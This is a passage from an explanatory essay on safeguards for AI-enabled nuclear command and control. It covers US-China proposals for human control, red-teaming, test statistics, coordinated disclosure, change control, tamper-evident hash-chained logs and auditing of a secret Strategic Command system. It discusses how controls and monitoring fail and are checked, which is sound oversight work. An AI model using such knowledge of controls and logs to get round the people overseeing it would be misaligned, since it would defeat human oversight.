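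American and Chinese experts have proposed limits that rivals could monitor more easily. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants to let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks against those systems, a hotline for military incidents involving AI, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments mean the same degree of automation by the term. A state can detect some attacks on its own networks, though it may struggle to tell whether a person ordered them.

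In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement has no enforcement or verification mechanism and treats it as a confidence-building measure. A channel could still be valuable during a false alarm, when one government needs to ask the other a question within minutes.

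### Finding and fixing flaws

Red teams look for failures that designers did not expect. They cost money, and they create a group of people who know where the control is weakest. They also need a way to report to someone senior enough to overrule the designers, or their findings may stay within the office whose work they criticize.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability than people may hope. If a control passes 300 random tests in a row, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Supporting the 0.001 per cent figure for three of five keyholders would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Nobody will run that many launch exercises, so very low estimates depend on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A red team is therefore most useful when it looks for anything the safeguards share that could make them fail together.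 Shanahan calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient" and adds that no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis.

Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, and publishing only after they have had time to do so. Wittmann and colleagues did this with the DNA screening software. Users remain exposed during the wait without knowing it, but the prospect of publication gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. Maintainers of a secret nuclear system lack that pressure, because whoever finds a flaw may never be allowed to publish it. Requiring unfixed flaws to be reported to a legislative committee after, say, 90 days would restore some of that pressure.

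Any fix to a control can introduce a new flaw or conceal an attempt at capture. Change control is a set of rules for reducing these risks. Typically, one person proposes the change, another reviews it, testers try it on a separate copy, and the old version stays available in case the new one fails. The rules should cover settings as well as code, as Anthropic's lapse with its contractors shows. A requirement that no single setting can turn off both the filters and the records would have made that gap easier to notice. These steps delay repairs, which is dangerous when the flaw is serious, so most organisations need a faster route for emergencies, with a full review afterwards.

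Logs record who approved, changed or overrode a control. A log is weak evidence if the person under suspicion can edit it. One remedy is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, computed with the kind of one-way calculation that SecureDNA applies to DNA sequences. Altering an old entry then changes every later hash. If an outside auditor keeps a copy of the latest hash, nobody can change earlier entries without the auditor noticing. The method cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Anyone who reads a detailed log can also learn a great deal about the staff, so the log itself could be misused.

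### Auditing a secret system

A US Strategic Command document gives an unusual view of how the military checks its own nuclear command system. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, requested it in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act and received a redacted version. Hayes (2026) explains the document's requirements in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

The instruction defines command and control procedures reliability as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon in time. Where feasible, each flight test should begin with an exercise message so that it covers the whole process. The armed services must report every year on their results, any changes to procedures and the effects of those changes. Their test databases must give reasons for failures and enough detail to reproduce the calculations. A service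 that cannot run enough tests must apply for a waiver and describe the risk. For one airborne radio link to the missile silos, a connection rate of 99 per cent is rated green, and anything below 96 per cent is rated red.

These are good auditing rules, and the requirement to explain failures is especially useful. But Hayes points out that the military leaves out the reliability of command procedures when it calculates the reliability of its weapons. For example, if 90 per cent of weapons work and 90 per cent of orders get through, only 81 per cent of the intended strikes will succeed, but a commander who knows only the first figure will expect 90 per cent. Hayes worries that such figures could make leaders too confident and so more willing to use the weapons. That is speculative, since nobody knows how much attention a president would pay to them, but the omission is still important.

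The measure also covers only the "always" half of the dilemma, because it counts valid orders that crews carry out. A crew that obeyed every message, valid or not, would score perfectly. The share of invalid orders that crews refuse in exercises would be an equally useful figure, and that crew would score very badly on it.

Even the people in charge can find the nuclear command system hard to understand, and auditors face the same difficulty with less access. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months but could not really explain why the system worked so well. Its builders had put it together 50 years earlier, using different kinds of pathways and structures.

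Secrecy makes outside audit harder. The auditors need security clearances, which the government under audit grants and can withdraw. They cannot publish their evidence, so other experts cannot correct their mistakes. Strategic Command even withheld some unclassified parts of the instruction, arguing that a reader who combined them could work out classified facts. This concern is legitimate but has no obvious limit, since almost any fact about a weapon might help a reader do this.

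Legislators can provide some of the missing oversight by hearing findings in closed session, asking why a department has not acted, and withholding money until it does. But few of them have the time or technical knowledge to challenge a confident general, and they cannot tell voters what they have learned. They would do better with permanent expert staff who have security clearances and do not depend on the defence department for their next job.

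After each review, governments could also publish the reviewers' names and how many recommendations they made, how many the department accepted and how many it has completed. An enemy would learn almost nothing from knowing that a department had completed 14 of 20 recommendations, but if the number was still 14 three years later, legislators and the public would know to ask about the other six.
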